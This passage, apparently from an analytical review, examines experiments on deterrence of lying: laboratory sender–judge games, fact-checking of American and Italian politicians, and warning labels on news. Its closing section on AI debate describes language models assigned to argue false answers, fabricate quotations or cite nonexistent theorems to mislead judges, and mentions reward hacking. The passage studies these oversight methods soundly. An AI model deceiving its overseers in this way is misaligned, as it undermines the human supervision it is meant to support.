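In 2022, Rentschler and Samad recruited 201 students at Utah State University. Each student played 20 rounds of one of four versions of a game, sometimes as a sender and sometimes as the judge. In the basic version, neither player knows whether a ball is red or blue. The sender buys a level of accuracy between 50% and 100%, and a computer produces a message about the color that is true with that probability. Accuracy of 75% costs $2.50, and 100% costs $10. The judge sees the message and its accuracy. If she accepts it, the sender earns $10, and she gains $10 if it is true or loses $10 if it is false. If she declines, neither earns anything.

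Competition adds a second sender, and the judge can accept at most one of the two messages. With checking, each message has a 25% chance of being checked. If a checked message is false, the computer deletes it and the sender has to pay for another. The judge knows about the checks but not which messages were checked.

| Version | Average accuracy bought | False share of accepted messages | Reduction |
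|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 74.3% | 24.8% | – |
| Checking | 75.4% | 18.5% | 6.3 points |
| Competition | 81.1% | 17.6% | 7.2 points |
| Both | 78.7% | 15.7% | 9.1 points |

The separate reductions add up to 13.5 points, but the joint reduction is only 9.1 points, which would make the safeguards substitutes. Some shortfall is expected because the check removes a quarter of false messages and competition leaves fewer to remove. If checking had not affected what the competing senders bought, it would have lowered their false share from 17.6% to about 13.8%, a joint reduction of 11 points.

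The experiment is too small to show whether competition and checking are substitutes, have effects that simply add up, or are mild complements. The version with both safeguards did not differ significantly from competition alone (p = 0.521) or from checking alone (p = 0.328). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. If accepted messages are independent, the 4.4-point shortfall has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

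The answer also depends on the outcome measured. The table leaves out the messages that judges declined, and judges declined fewer when there were two senders. An earlier version of the paper, *Reducing Misinformation on Social Media* (Samad and Rentschler, 2023), gives the acceptance rates, which range from 79% with checking to 92% with both safeguards. Together with the false shares, these rates imply that a judge gained about $4.15 a round with neither safeguard, $4.95 with checking, $5.84 with competition and $6.34 with both. Having both safeguards added $2.19 over having neither, close to the $2.49 sum of their separate gains.

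### Why checking did not make senders more careful

Rentschler and Samad's theory predicts that a lone sender will buy less accuracy when there are checks, because the checks remove some false messages. For example, if the judge accepts only messages with at least a 75% chance of being true, a message bought at 69.2% accuracy meets her standard once it has passed the check. In the laboratory, lone senders did not buy less accuracy, and judges did not require less.

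Senders had little reason to raise their accuracy either. A sender who bought 75% accuracy had a 6.25% chance of losing his message and paying again, which added about 17 cents to his expected cost. Moving up to 80% would have cost him $1.10. The check reduced false messages only by deleting them. Rentschler and Samad expect it to improve accuracy too in a longer relationship, where senders have reputations to lose.

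Competition changed what senders bought, since the judge usually wants the more accurate message and the losing sender still pays for his. Judges also became choosier. Samad and Rentschler report in the 2023 version that judges accepted every 85%-accurate message from a lone sender, but when the better of two messages was 85% accurate, they accepted it only 92% of the time. They were equally choosy whether or not the two messages agreed.

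The evidence that checking weakens this effect of competition is less clear than Rentschler and Samad conclude. They cite a p-value of 0.012 for the difference in accuracy between competition alone and competition with checking, but a note to their graph of the same results gives 0.189. Their text assigns 0.189 to the difference between competition with checking and checking alone. That difference is larger (3.38 points, against 2.06), and the groups are of similar size, so one would expect its p-value to be the smaller of the two.

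A rough calculation from the means and standard deviations in the 2023 version gives a p-value of about 0.23 for comparing competition with and without checking, and about 0.01 for comparing both safeguards to checking alone. The text probably has the two values swapped. Samad and Rentschler also stated in 2023 that checking made no statistically significant difference to accuracy when there was competition, so the apparent harm may be due to chance.

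The experiment also differs from the bridge dispute. Its false messages are errors by senders who bought too little accuracy, and the senders do not care which color the judge believes. Neither sender can contradict the other to expose him. Because the check deletes false messages instead of flagging them, the judge never learns that a particular sender produced one. The results apply more directly to two newspapers competing for readers than to two engineers defending opposite answers.

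### A detector without an opponent

In *Bayesian Persuasion with Fact-Checking*, Samad and Rentschler tested Min and Ederer's prediction that a lone advocate who commits to a lying rate will lie more as detection improves. They divided 240 students equally among detection rates of 0, 25, 50 and 75%. In another experiment, the same researchers studied senders who know the truth.

An urn holds one red ball and two blue ones. The computer draws one at random, and only the advocate sees it. He then commits to one probability of telling the truth when the ball is red and another when it is blue. The judge sees these probabilities, his message, and any flag. She earns $2 for naming the right color, and he earns $2 whenever she says red.

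Min and Ederer's formulas imply that the advocate should call a blue ball red 50% of the time without a detector, 67% of the time when the detector catches 25% of lies, every time when it catches 50%, and about 93% of the time when it catches 75%. They also imply that the detector helps the judge only if it catches more than half of all lies.

Samad and Rentschler found no meaningful change in lying as the detection rate increased. The judges behaved much as the theory assumes, choosing a color more often as the evidence for it became stronger. If advocates don't lie more as detection improves, even a weak detector is useful. For example, if advocates called a blue ball red half the time at every detection rate, a judge who believed unflagged messages would err 33% of the time without a detector, 25% at a detection rate of 25%, and 17% at a detection rate of 50%.

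Samad and Rentschler favor the explanation that the advocates disliked lying. They also suggest that the students may not have worked out the best strategy, or may not have expected the judges to reason correctly about probabilities. These explanations lead to different forecasts outside the laboratory, because a professional witness might still dislike lying, while a few years of practice or a good lawyer might correct a failure to calculate. The students kept the same role for 20 paid rounds, which gave them some chance to learn, though only $2 was at stake in each round.

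### Opposed experts who know the answer

*Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) reports an experiment with two advocates who know the truth and want opposite outcomes. Students had 60 seconds to answer each two-choice mathematics problem from the SAT, an American university entrance test. They gained 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. Before each problem, the experimenters picked two students at random, showed them the answer, and had each report "a" or "b" to the others.

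One of these experts gained 50 cents for every student who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every student who did not. The other had the reverse incentives. Everyone knew the two were opponents, but the students acting as judges did not know which one gained when they answered correctly. In theory, they should have ignored both reports and solved the problem themselves, as a control group did.

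Instead, the judges did better than the control group. Boudreau and McCubbins trace this to problems on which both experts told the truth. The judges apparently trusted any answer the two agreed on, and this worked because the hostile expert was sometimes honest even when he had no financial reason to be.

Other versions added a penalty of $15, $5 or $1 for any false report. The hostile expert gains 50 cents for each judge who answers wrongly and loses 50 cents for each who answers correctly, so turning a right answer into a wrong one is worth $1 to him. With the usual 11 judges, a lie could earn him at most $11. A $15 penalty makes honesty the better choice whatever the judges do, while a $1 penalty should deter him only if he expects to mislead at most one judge. Yet Boudreau and McCubbins found that the smaller penalties could be as effective as the large one, both in making experts honest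 and in improving the judges' answers.

Another set of versions resembles the example of the clerk in the bridge case. The experimenters checked both reports, either always or with a 50% chance, and silently replaced any false report with the right answer. Without a penalty, a hostile expert loses nothing by lying under this check, because if the check happens, the judges hear the truth, just as they would have if he had been honest. In some versions, an expert caught lying also lost $1 or $2. Boudreau and McCubbins found that this small penalty greatly increased the check's effect on honesty and on the judges' answers.

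The dollar amounts alone do not explain that result. Suppose the check happens half the time, the penalty is $1, and two conflicting reports would mislead half of the 11 judges. A lie then earns the hostile expert $2.75 on average (half of $5.50) and costs him 50 cents, so he should keep lying. People may respond to a small penalty because it marks lying as a breach of the rules, as well as costing them money. If so, the small game with two engineers and a clerk overstates the penalty needed to deter lying, at least for advocates who are somewhat reluctant to lie.

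This experiment includes nearly every element of the full case, but it can't separate the effects of the two safeguards. Every version with a check or a penalty also had two experts, so the results don't show whether the check would have worked as well with only one. Boudreau and McCubbins also always applied the check to both experts, so they didn't test the effects of a detector that covers only one side.

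Some versions of the experiments allowed a richer form of rebuttal, in which each expert could give up to three reasons for his answer and respond to the other's. The judges then read a transcript. The experts did not become more honest, and their reports always conflicted, but the judges did better than they had without the reasons. Boudreau and McCubbins regard the exchange as cheap talk, but a student who can follow the algebra can test a reason for herself. A sound reason therefore works partly as proof, which gives the honest expert a rebuttal strength above zero. How much this helps presumably depends on the judge, and the students' SAT mathematics scores ranged from 450 to a perfect 800.

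### A second advocate when lies cost money

A second advocate helped much less in an experiment on Vaccari's theory. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, had 192 students at the University of Trento play 30 rounds in groups of three. Two advocates see a number between −100 and +100, usually close to zero. One wants the third player, the judge, to say that it is positive, and the other wants the judge to say that it is negative. Each advocate reports a number and pays more the further his report is from the truth. Winning earns him enough to cover the payment for a misstatement of up to 96. The comparison version is identical except that only the first advocate reports.

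The judges were right 72.2% of the time with one advocate and 74.0% with two, and adding the second advocate did not significantly change the judges' earnings. The share of reports that were exactly truthful fell from 56.5% to 49.2%, though Albertazzi and colleagues did not formally test that difference. A win was worth 800 points, and the advocates' total spending on misreporting more than doubled, from 86 points per round to 182, so competition left the three players worse off as a group.

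Albertazzi and colleagues also calculate the expected results of their experiment under each of the two equilibria that Sanesi and Vaccari compare in arguing for a second sender. The table's predictions of the judge's accuracy follow from the earnings they report.

| | One advocate, predicted | One advocate, observed | Two advocates, predicted | Two advocates, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate reports the wrong sign when the truth is against him | 95% | 39% | 60% | 41–46% |
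| Judge is right | 53% | 72% | 62% | 74% |

In theory, a lone advocate lies almost every time the truth is against them, and an opponent reduces this lying. But lone advocates in the experiment lied in only 39% of such cases, so an opponent had much less lying to prevent. Judges did better than predicted in both versions, and adding a second advocate helped them less than half as much as expected.

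This result weakens the particular comparison that favors competition, but it does not rule out the theory as a whole, because both versions of the game also have equilibria in which the judge is always right. The students' behavior fell between the best and worst equilibria. The experiment also included no detector, so it cannot show whether flags would have made the second advocate more useful. Every lie carried a certain cost in the experiment, whereas a clerk's check catches only some lies.

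Earlier experiments give mixed results. Albertazzi and colleagues report that two 2019 studies, one by Battaglini and co-authors and one by Minozzi and Woon, found that a second expert did not improve decisions about a single quantity. But in a 2016 experiment by Minozzi and Woon, two senders whose preferences were private came close to revealing everything. Albertazzi and colleagues also describe a 2023 experiment by Agranov and co-authors, in which sellers who had to pay for their lies lied more often when they had competitors, and buyers became more credulous.

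### How judges handle contradictions

Judges in Albertazzi and colleagues' experiment were right 74% of the time on average, but 95% of the time when both advocates reported the same sign and 49% when the signs conflicted. These figures imply that the advocates contradicted each other in roughly 46% of rounds. In those rounds, the judges chose each side about equally often and did no better than chance. The small game with two engineers assumes the same behavior after an unresolved contradiction.

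As in Vaccari's model, agreement between opposed advocates is strong evidence. It is much weaker evidence when the two are on the same side. In *Cheap Talk Games with Two-Senders and Different Modes of Communication*, Bayindir, Gurdal and colleagues (2019) gave two senders identical payoffs that were directly opposed to the judge's. When the senders reported simultaneously, matching messages were true only 58.2% of the time.

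When the second sender heard the first sender's message before speaking, the two messages matched slightly less than half the time, and matching messages were true 54.5% of the time. Second senders told the truth 58.9% of the time after a lie and 54% of the time after a true message. A judge who heard a lie followed by a correction could not tell which message was true, because a true message followed by a lie looks the same.

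When the decision is a matter of degree, judges can compromise. In *Communication with multiple senders*, Vespa and Wilson (2016) studied judges who received recommendations from two experts with known biases. Each expert wanted the decision to differ from the truth by only a limited amount. When the biases ran in opposite directions, judges chose a weighted average of the two recommendations and gave more weight to the less biased expert. When the biases ran in the same direction, judges commonly took the recommendation that seemed less exaggerated and adjusted it by a fixed amount.

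Vespa and Wilson based their experiment on Battaglini's method for learning the whole truth about two quantities. In the easiest version, each expert was biased on one question and impartial on the other, like the steel supplier and the haulage firm. Judges chose from 129,600 possible answers, and just under a quarter of their decisions matched the truth exactly. Many others came close.

The method should also work when each expert is biased on both questions, but then the judge has to use what the experts say about one question to correct their advice on the other. The students instead treated the questions as unrelated and learned less, even though the experts exaggerated in much the same way as before. Vespa and Wilson suggest that whoever controls the terms of a debate should divide the issues so that each expert is impartial on one of them.

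## Evidence from fact-checked politicians and labelled news

Political fact-checkers do for voters roughly what the clerk does for the judge, but they can check only a small share of what politicians say. Field experiments in the United States and Italy suggest that politicians make fewer false statements when fact-checkers threaten to expose them or actually do, although the American result is fragile. Neither experiment measured how a politician's opponents behave when nobody checks them. Experiments with labelled headlines measure how people in the judge's position treat claims that carry no warning.

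### Why PolitiFact's ratings are not lying rates

PolitiFact rates statements on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Andreottola and Louis-Sidois compiled its ratings from January 2009 to January 2013, when PolitiFact was the main political fact-checker in the United States. They used OpenAI's technology to assign speakers to parties, and they counted every rating of "half true" or worse as false.

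| | Statements checked | Share rated false | Number rated false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | about 2,200 | 69% | about 1,520 |
| Democrats | about 1,200 | 56% | about 670 |

PolitiFact uses "half true" for statements that are partly accurate but omit important details or context, so some of these statements are misleading rather than false. A rating also doesn't show whether the speaker knew the statement was false, which a lie requires.

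The larger problem is that PolitiFact chose which statements to check. If each party made 10,000 checkable statements in those four years, 2,000 of them false, PolitiFact would have produced this record by checking 76% of false and 9% of true Republican statements, and 34% of false and 7% of true Democratic ones. If it instead checked half of all false statements and a tenth of all true ones for both parties, the same record would mean that 31% of Republican statements and 20% of Democratic ones were false. In both cases, the shares in the table are far above the actual rates because PolitiFact checks a larger fraction of false statements than of true ones.

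Fact-checkers' choice of statements can distort the figures even without a partisan motive. Mattozzi and colleagues note that the Washington Post's fact-checkers look for newsworthy statements, while Pagella Politica, the leading Italian fact-checker, tries not to concentrate on one politician or party. Politicians may also adjust to whom the checker examines, as in Andreottola and Louis-Sidois's model. We therefore cannot tell from PolitiFact's record how checking Republicans 1.8 times as often as Democrats affected either party's honesty.

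### Warning American legislators

Nyhan and Reifler (2014), in *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, randomly chose which politicians to warn about fact-checking, because they could not control whom PolitiFact checked. They divided 1,169 legislators, from nine states where PolitiFact had a local affiliate, into three groups of about 390. Before the November 2012 election, they sent each legislator in one group three letters about the damage a bad rating could do to a politician's reputation and electoral prospects. Each letter included two "Pants on Fire" verdicts as examples. The second group received letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, and the third received nothing. The second and third groups did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

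| Outcome, 24 August to 6 November 2012 | Warned | Not warned | p-value (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact rating of "half true" or worse | 4 (1.0%) | 14 (1.8%) | 0.125 |
| Accuracy questioned in the press | 1 (0.3%) | 8 (1.0%) | 0.042 |
| Either | 5 (1.3%) | 22 (2.8%) | 0.028 |

If the warnings had made no difference, about 11 of the warned legislators would have faced criticism instead of five. But the comparison depends on 27 people, and the p-values count only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would roughly double them, raising the combined p-value to about 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

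Nyhan and Reifler also counted public criticism rather than false statements, and a warned legislator could have avoided criticism either by being more accurate or by making fewer specific claims. The warned legislators received about as much press coverage as the others and had websites of similar size, so they apparently did not speak less in public, but nobody measured how specific their statements were.

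If the warnings did work, it is hard to explain why using the small game with two engineers. Nyhan and Reifler think public criticism probably catches only a tiny fraction of politicians' inaccurate statements. If 2% of lies were detected, the penalty in the game would have to be 24.5 times the value of winning to stop an advocate from lying. The letters may have made the risk seem larger than it was, or reminded legislators that they ought to be accurate. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Boudreau and McCubbins's students also responded to penalties that looked too small to deter them.

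Ma (2023), in *Fact-checking as a deterrent?*, later tried to reproduce this result with a similar treatment, based on a partnership between local media and fact-checking organisations. Ma measured the accuracy of legislators' posts on Twitter around Donald Trump's first impeachment trial and found only limited evidence of an effect, even in the media markets that the partnership covered.

### Checking Italian members of parliament

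Mattozzi and colleagues randomized which politicians were fact-checked. For 16 weeks in 2021, they tracked the public statements of 55 mid-ranking Italian members of parliament (MPs), as reported by the main news agencies. In each of ten weeks, they randomly drew one MP from those who had made an incorrect statement the week before, then one of that MP's incorrect statements. Pagella Politica published a fact-check of the statement the following Monday and tagged the MP on Twitter. No MP could be drawn twice, so ten received a fact-check and 45 did not.

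| Statements per week by the checked MPs | Average before the checks | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.67 | −0.38 |
| Correct | 1.07 | −0.04 |
| All, including unverifiable ones | 52.2 | −6.5 |

The number of incorrect statements fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how much the weekly numbers normally vary, and the effect lasted up to eight weeks. The change in the number of correct statements was indistinguishable from zero, and the fall in the total number of statements was only marginally significant.

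Some decline was likely even without a check, because an MP drawn after a bad week will often do better the next week. Mattozzi and colleagues tested this by pretending that the draw had picked other eligible MPs. Those MPs also made fewer incorrect statements afterwards, but their average decline was less than half as large. Comparing only MPs who were eligible in the same week reduces the estimated effect of a check from 0.38 to 0.27 statements, about 40% of the earlier average. The lower estimate is probably safer. A pilot study and an observational sample also suggest a reduction, and the three samples together include 20 checked politicians.

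In Rentschler and Samad's laboratory experiment, senders did not become more careful when checks deleted false messages. Unlike those senders, a politician who is publicly fact-checked risks their reputation. *The Reputational Penalty* (2025) reports three studies in which fact-checks of false claims about abortion worsened people's attitudes toward the political figures who had spread the claims. Other studies that Andreottola and Louis-Sidois cite found little effect on voters' support, so the size of the penalty c in politics remains uncertain.

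It is also unclear why an MP would be more careful after a check than before it. Pagella Politica rarely returns to the same mid-ranking politician. It had previously published negative checks on 31 of the 55 MPs, but more than one on only 11 of them, with a median gap of 98 days. In the small game, a flag changes neither the detection rate nor the penalty for the next lie, so an engineer would behave as before. Mattozzi and colleagues suggest that each additional exposure harms a politician more than the last. They point out that MPs with a negative check in the previous year responded more strongly than the rest, which also makes honest mistakes a less likely explanation. However, only two of the ten checked MPs had received a negative check in the previous year.

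Min and Ederer's testing firm could make a detector useless by replacing lies with vague statements. Mattozzi and colleagues see a similar shift among fact-checked MPs in Italy, but their estimates suggest that it was small. The checked MPs mostly said less, making about six fewer unverifiable statements a week. The unverifiable share of their statements rose only from 96.7% to 97.1%, because verifiable statements fell proportionally more. An MP who says nothing has not conceded anything, and voters may not notice that a claim is missing.

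Across the three samples, politicians made 62,918 statements, of which only 2,257 (3.6%) could be checked. About a fifth of those were incorrect.

### Rivals whom nobody checked

Theoretical predictions for the unchecked side differ. The unchecked engineer in the small game may lie less, while the unchecked politician in Andreottola and Louis-Sidois's model can lie whenever she lacks a true fact. A field experiment could distinguish these outcomes by checking one of two direct opponents and recording what both said afterwards.

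Nyhan and Reifler did not attempt this. They assumed that a letter to one legislator did not affect the others, partly because the legislatures were out of session and the members had little contact. Their sample was sitting legislators, so it left out most of their challengers. All the legislators in the sample worked under the same PolitiFact affiliates, and the letters only made the threat of fact-checking more prominent for some of them.

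Mattozzi and coauthors came closer by looking for changes among an MP's colleagues after the MP was fact-checked. They found no significant effect on members of the same party, party members in the same chamber, or members of the same parliamentary commission. Commission members can belong to opposing parties, but the test does not separate opponents from allies.

Those results are also too imprecise to show that colleagues did not react. Members of the checked MP's party had been making about 0.06 incorrect statements a week. The estimated change is 0.003, with a margin of error of about 0.05 either way, so their rate could have fallen by as much as three-quarters or risen by as much as four-fifths. For commission colleagues, the estimated rise is 0.032, but it could be as high as 0.075, which would more than double their earlier average of 0.06.

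The main result could also be biased if unchecked MPs lied more because a rival was checked and this reaction went unmeasured, since the checked MP would then look better by comparison. But even a rise of 0.075 would account for only a fifth of the estimated 0.38 reduction, so the evidence that a check restrains the MP who receives it is much stronger than the evidence about its effect on anyone else.

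Every MP in the experiment could expect an occasional check throughout the study, and an advertising campaign around parliament publicised each check. The estimates therefore measure the effect of receiving a check where checks already exist. As a result, they do not show what would happen if fact-checkers permanently ignored one party, or test Min and Ederer's prediction that an advocate lies more when the judge knows that detection has improved.

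### False headlines without a warning

In the small game with a one-sided detector, the judge believes the engineer whose claim has survived a check. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, tested whether ordinary readers reason similarly. They recruited 5,271 Americans online and showed them 12 true and 12 false news headlines. Some participants saw the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines, while a control group saw no warnings.

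On a scale from 0 to 1, the control group rated the accuracy of false headlines at 0.220 on average. A warning reduced this to 0.187. The average rating for false headlines without a warning rose to 0.229 when other headlines had one, an increase that the study calls the implied truth effect. The average for true headlines rose by a similar amount, from 0.530 to 0.542.

In a second experiment, 1,568 participants said whether they would consider sharing each headline. One group saw a conspicuous "FALSE" stamp on 12 of 16 false headlines. Another group saw those stamps and also a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of 16 true headlines.

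| Would consider sharing a false headline | Stamped "FALSE" | Unstamped |
|---|---|---|
| No stamps used | – | 29.8% |
| "FALSE" stamps only | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps | 13.7% | 26.9% |

With "FALSE" stamps alone, 38.3% of participants thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines. Adding "TRUE" stamps reduced this to 16.0% and eliminated the effect on sharing. People are therefore less likely to think a detector has verified the lies it misses if it also confirms true claims, as in Levkun's model.

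Some extra trust in unmarked headlines is reasonable. In the first experiment, 12 of the 18 unmarked headlines were true, so a reader who understood the procedure but could not otherwise tell true headlines from false should have raised her belief in unmarked headlines from 50% to 67% and lowered her belief in marked ones to zero. Her average belief in false headlines would then have fallen from 50% to 33%. Actual readers moved much less in both directions, and partial labelling is potentially harmful because they respond weakly to the warnings.

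Pennycook and colleagues calculate that labelling fewer than a third of false headlines increases their average credibility and spread. The figures for false headlines imply a threshold of about 32% in the second experiment and 21% in the first. Both thresholds assume that unlabelled headlines gain as much when labels are rare as when they are common, which Pennycook and colleagues doubt. Delay also matters, because every false headline circulates unlabelled until somebody checks it. A leaked Facebook email from 2017 indicated that the company took more than three days to label a story after fact-checkers had disputed it.

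The effect of a label on the item that carries it is less controversial. *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (Martel and Rand, 2024) reviews research suggesting that labels reduce both belief in misinformation and its spread. But Quartz's *The risk of putting warning labels on election misinformation* reports disagreement over whether labels change the total amount of misinformation that spreads on a platform. Pennycook and colleagues' second experiment reproduced the result of their first with a different label and outcome measure, but both used online participants, and the sharing decisions were hypothetical.

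Neither experiment tested one-sided detection, because both put warnings on headlines favorable to each party. The headlines were also fixed, whereas an advocate would change his claims in response to the warnings. If only one party's falsehoods carried warnings and readers knew it, they would have reason to put more trust in that party's unmarked claims, but not in the other party's. Readers who mistook the lack of a warning for verification might also trust the other party's claims more, even though nobody had checked them. The judge in the small game never makes this mistake, because she knows which engineer the clerk examines.

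The experiments do bear on whom to check. When only "FALSE" stamps were used, a stamp reduced willingness to share false headlines more if they suited the reader's politics (from 33.7% to 16.7%) than if they did not (from 26.0% to 14.7%). In the small game, it is likewise better to check the advocate whom the judge is inclined to believe. But checking the other advocate may change no verdicts in the game, whereas the stamps also made people less willing to share headlines that went against their politics.

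## Experiments with language models

Researchers have used language models as both advocates and judges, and have trained lie detectors that read a model's internal state. No published experiment appears to have given a debate judge a lie detector for either debater. The nearest substitute is software that checks whether a debater's quotations are genuine. Khan, Hughes and colleagues found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) that judges are less accurate when quotations are not checked, whether they hear one advocate or two.

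### One advocate or two

Most debate experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge hears a single advocate, the consultant, and can usually question it before deciding. In the standard version, the experimenters assign the consultant one of two answers to argue for, and that answer is correct half the time. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a position similar to the judge's.

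*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* introduced consultancy in 2023. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not read, while the advocates had the full text and could show the judges short extracts. The first advocates were people, many of them from a university debating team. When GPT-4 replaced them, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Khan and colleagues then used a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument and kept the one a second model rated most persuasive.

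| Advocates | Judges | Accuracy without advocates | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Adding an opponent helped most when the judge was a language model, because a lone consultant easily misled such judges. Greater persuasiveness lowered judges' accuracy with a lone consultant but raised it in debates.

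Most of the remaining mistakes in debates came from weak rebuttals. Khan and colleagues read every transcript that led a human judge to the wrong answer. In 67% of these debates, the honest side had chosen its quotations poorly, often overlooking one that would have disproved the other side's claim. In 74% of these consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The strength of a rebuttal therefore depended on the honest side's skill at finding proof, as well as on whether the proof existed.

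### A detector for false quotations

In the 2023 experiment, the judge's screen highlighted verbatim quotations in yellow. Khan and colleagues used software that compared each quotation with the story and marked it as verified if it matched exactly and unverified otherwise. They instructed judges to trust only the verified quotations.

This detector catches nearly every invented quotation but no false conclusions drawn from genuine ones. In the bridge case, the clerk could confirm that a sentence appears in the laboratory report, but not that it supports what the engineer says about the concrete. The software also marks an honest debater's copying error as unverified. Unverified quotations from honest advocates contributed to 3% of the wrong verdicts in consultancies and to none in debates. Language-model judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, despite their instructions.

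Khan and colleagues also ran consultancies and debates in which the advocates could argue but not quote. Accuracy fell in both, because advocates for the wrong answer could lie more easily. Together with the standard versions, these provide the four situations needed to test for substitutes and complements, but the researchers do not compare the two losses in accuracy in their discussion. Removing quotations also took away the honest advocate's means of proof, so it weakened rebuttal as well as detection. To isolate the effect of detection, the experiment would have needed a version in which advocates could quote freely but the judge could not tell real quotations from invented ones.

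In another version, the advocates could show quotations but not argue. Judges did much better than when they saw both quotations and arguments, because any free argument helped the dishonest side. This agrees with the theory that opposed advocates inform a judge mainly through evidence they cannot fake. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence because, without it, a dishonest debater could make up a different story.

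Debaters can mislead with genuine evidence. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a protocol can require debaters to report accurately and still let them choose their interpretation strategically. In some debates, checking quotations would reveal little. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), two models accuse different suspects in a detective story, only one of whom is guilty. Both have the same evidence, and each opens with facts from the story that favor its side.

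When the judge cannot look up a claim, a strict rule can replace a detector. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) warns a mathematics judge that a debater may cite theorems that do not exist, and tells it to reject any solution that relies on an advanced outside result without proving it. This rule stops invented theorems from winning, but it also penalises a debater who cites a real one without proof.

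### A critic when nothing is hidden

In the experiments with stories, an opponent could help the judge just by showing more of the text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed that advantage by letting the judge see the whole problem and the proposed answer. Its experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver works out a rule from examples of colored grids.

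In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, one copy of a model proposes an answer and argues for it, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. In debate, a second copy acts as critic and may agree or disagree. The comparison version has no critic, and the first model, called the consultant, defends its own answer instead of one the experimenters assigned. The judge is scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

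| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

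The three large gains are statistically significant, although the first falls to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. The gains come mainly from judges approving fewer wrong answers. The share they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in these three pairings, while they rejected correct answers about as often as before.

Elasky and colleagues find that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked its objections instead of treating them as testimony. They caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The debater's lead in solving problems does not explain the pattern, since a lead of 8.5 points goes with a large gain in the first row, while a lead of 13.2 points goes with no gain in the second.

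In the two pairings that did not gain, judges checked the answers far less often when a critic was present, a drop of tens of percentage points. If the judge's own checking counts as a detector, the critic's presence weakened it. Fluet and Lanzi's model predicts a similar loss of effort, although in their model the two parties search less for evidence. The judges' scores barely changed, so whatever the critic contributed roughly made up for the skipped checks.

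Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement. Later rounds, in which the proposer and critic answered each other, made no measurable difference. This critic may agree with the proposer, which makes it as much like the clerk as the opposing engineer, so the result applies less directly to advocates who must always disagree.

### Judges who already hold a view

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, without hidden texts or verified quotations. Each copy made three statements of up to 100 words. The judges chose between a true and a false claim before and after the debate.

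People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028), but did not change significantly after a consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%). The percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people. The debate group happened to start below 50%, so answering at random the second time would have raised its accuracy by about nine points. Its final accuracy is not clearly better than chance, or than the consultancy group's. A separate group, whose members read a debate before discussing it, provides some evidence that debate helps. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion, although that gain was not significant after a correction for the number of tests.

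For language-model judges, the effect of debate depended on the model.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Most of these judges already knew the right answer, so debate could mislead more of them than it could inform. The people are more like the judge in the bridge case, who cannot tell beforehand which engineer is right.

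Carro and colleagues also instructed models to begin with either a true or a false general belief about the topic. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, debate mostly strengthened the judge's initial belief. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. The judge in the small game likewise follows her initial belief when two advocates contradict each other and nothing else separates them. A consultant moved Claude Sonnet 4 away from its initial belief, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% when the belief was true and raising it from 11% to 21% when it was false. Debate did not strengthen the initial belief of every model, however. It raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.5% to 20.2% when that model started with a false belief.

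### Arguing against one's own beliefs

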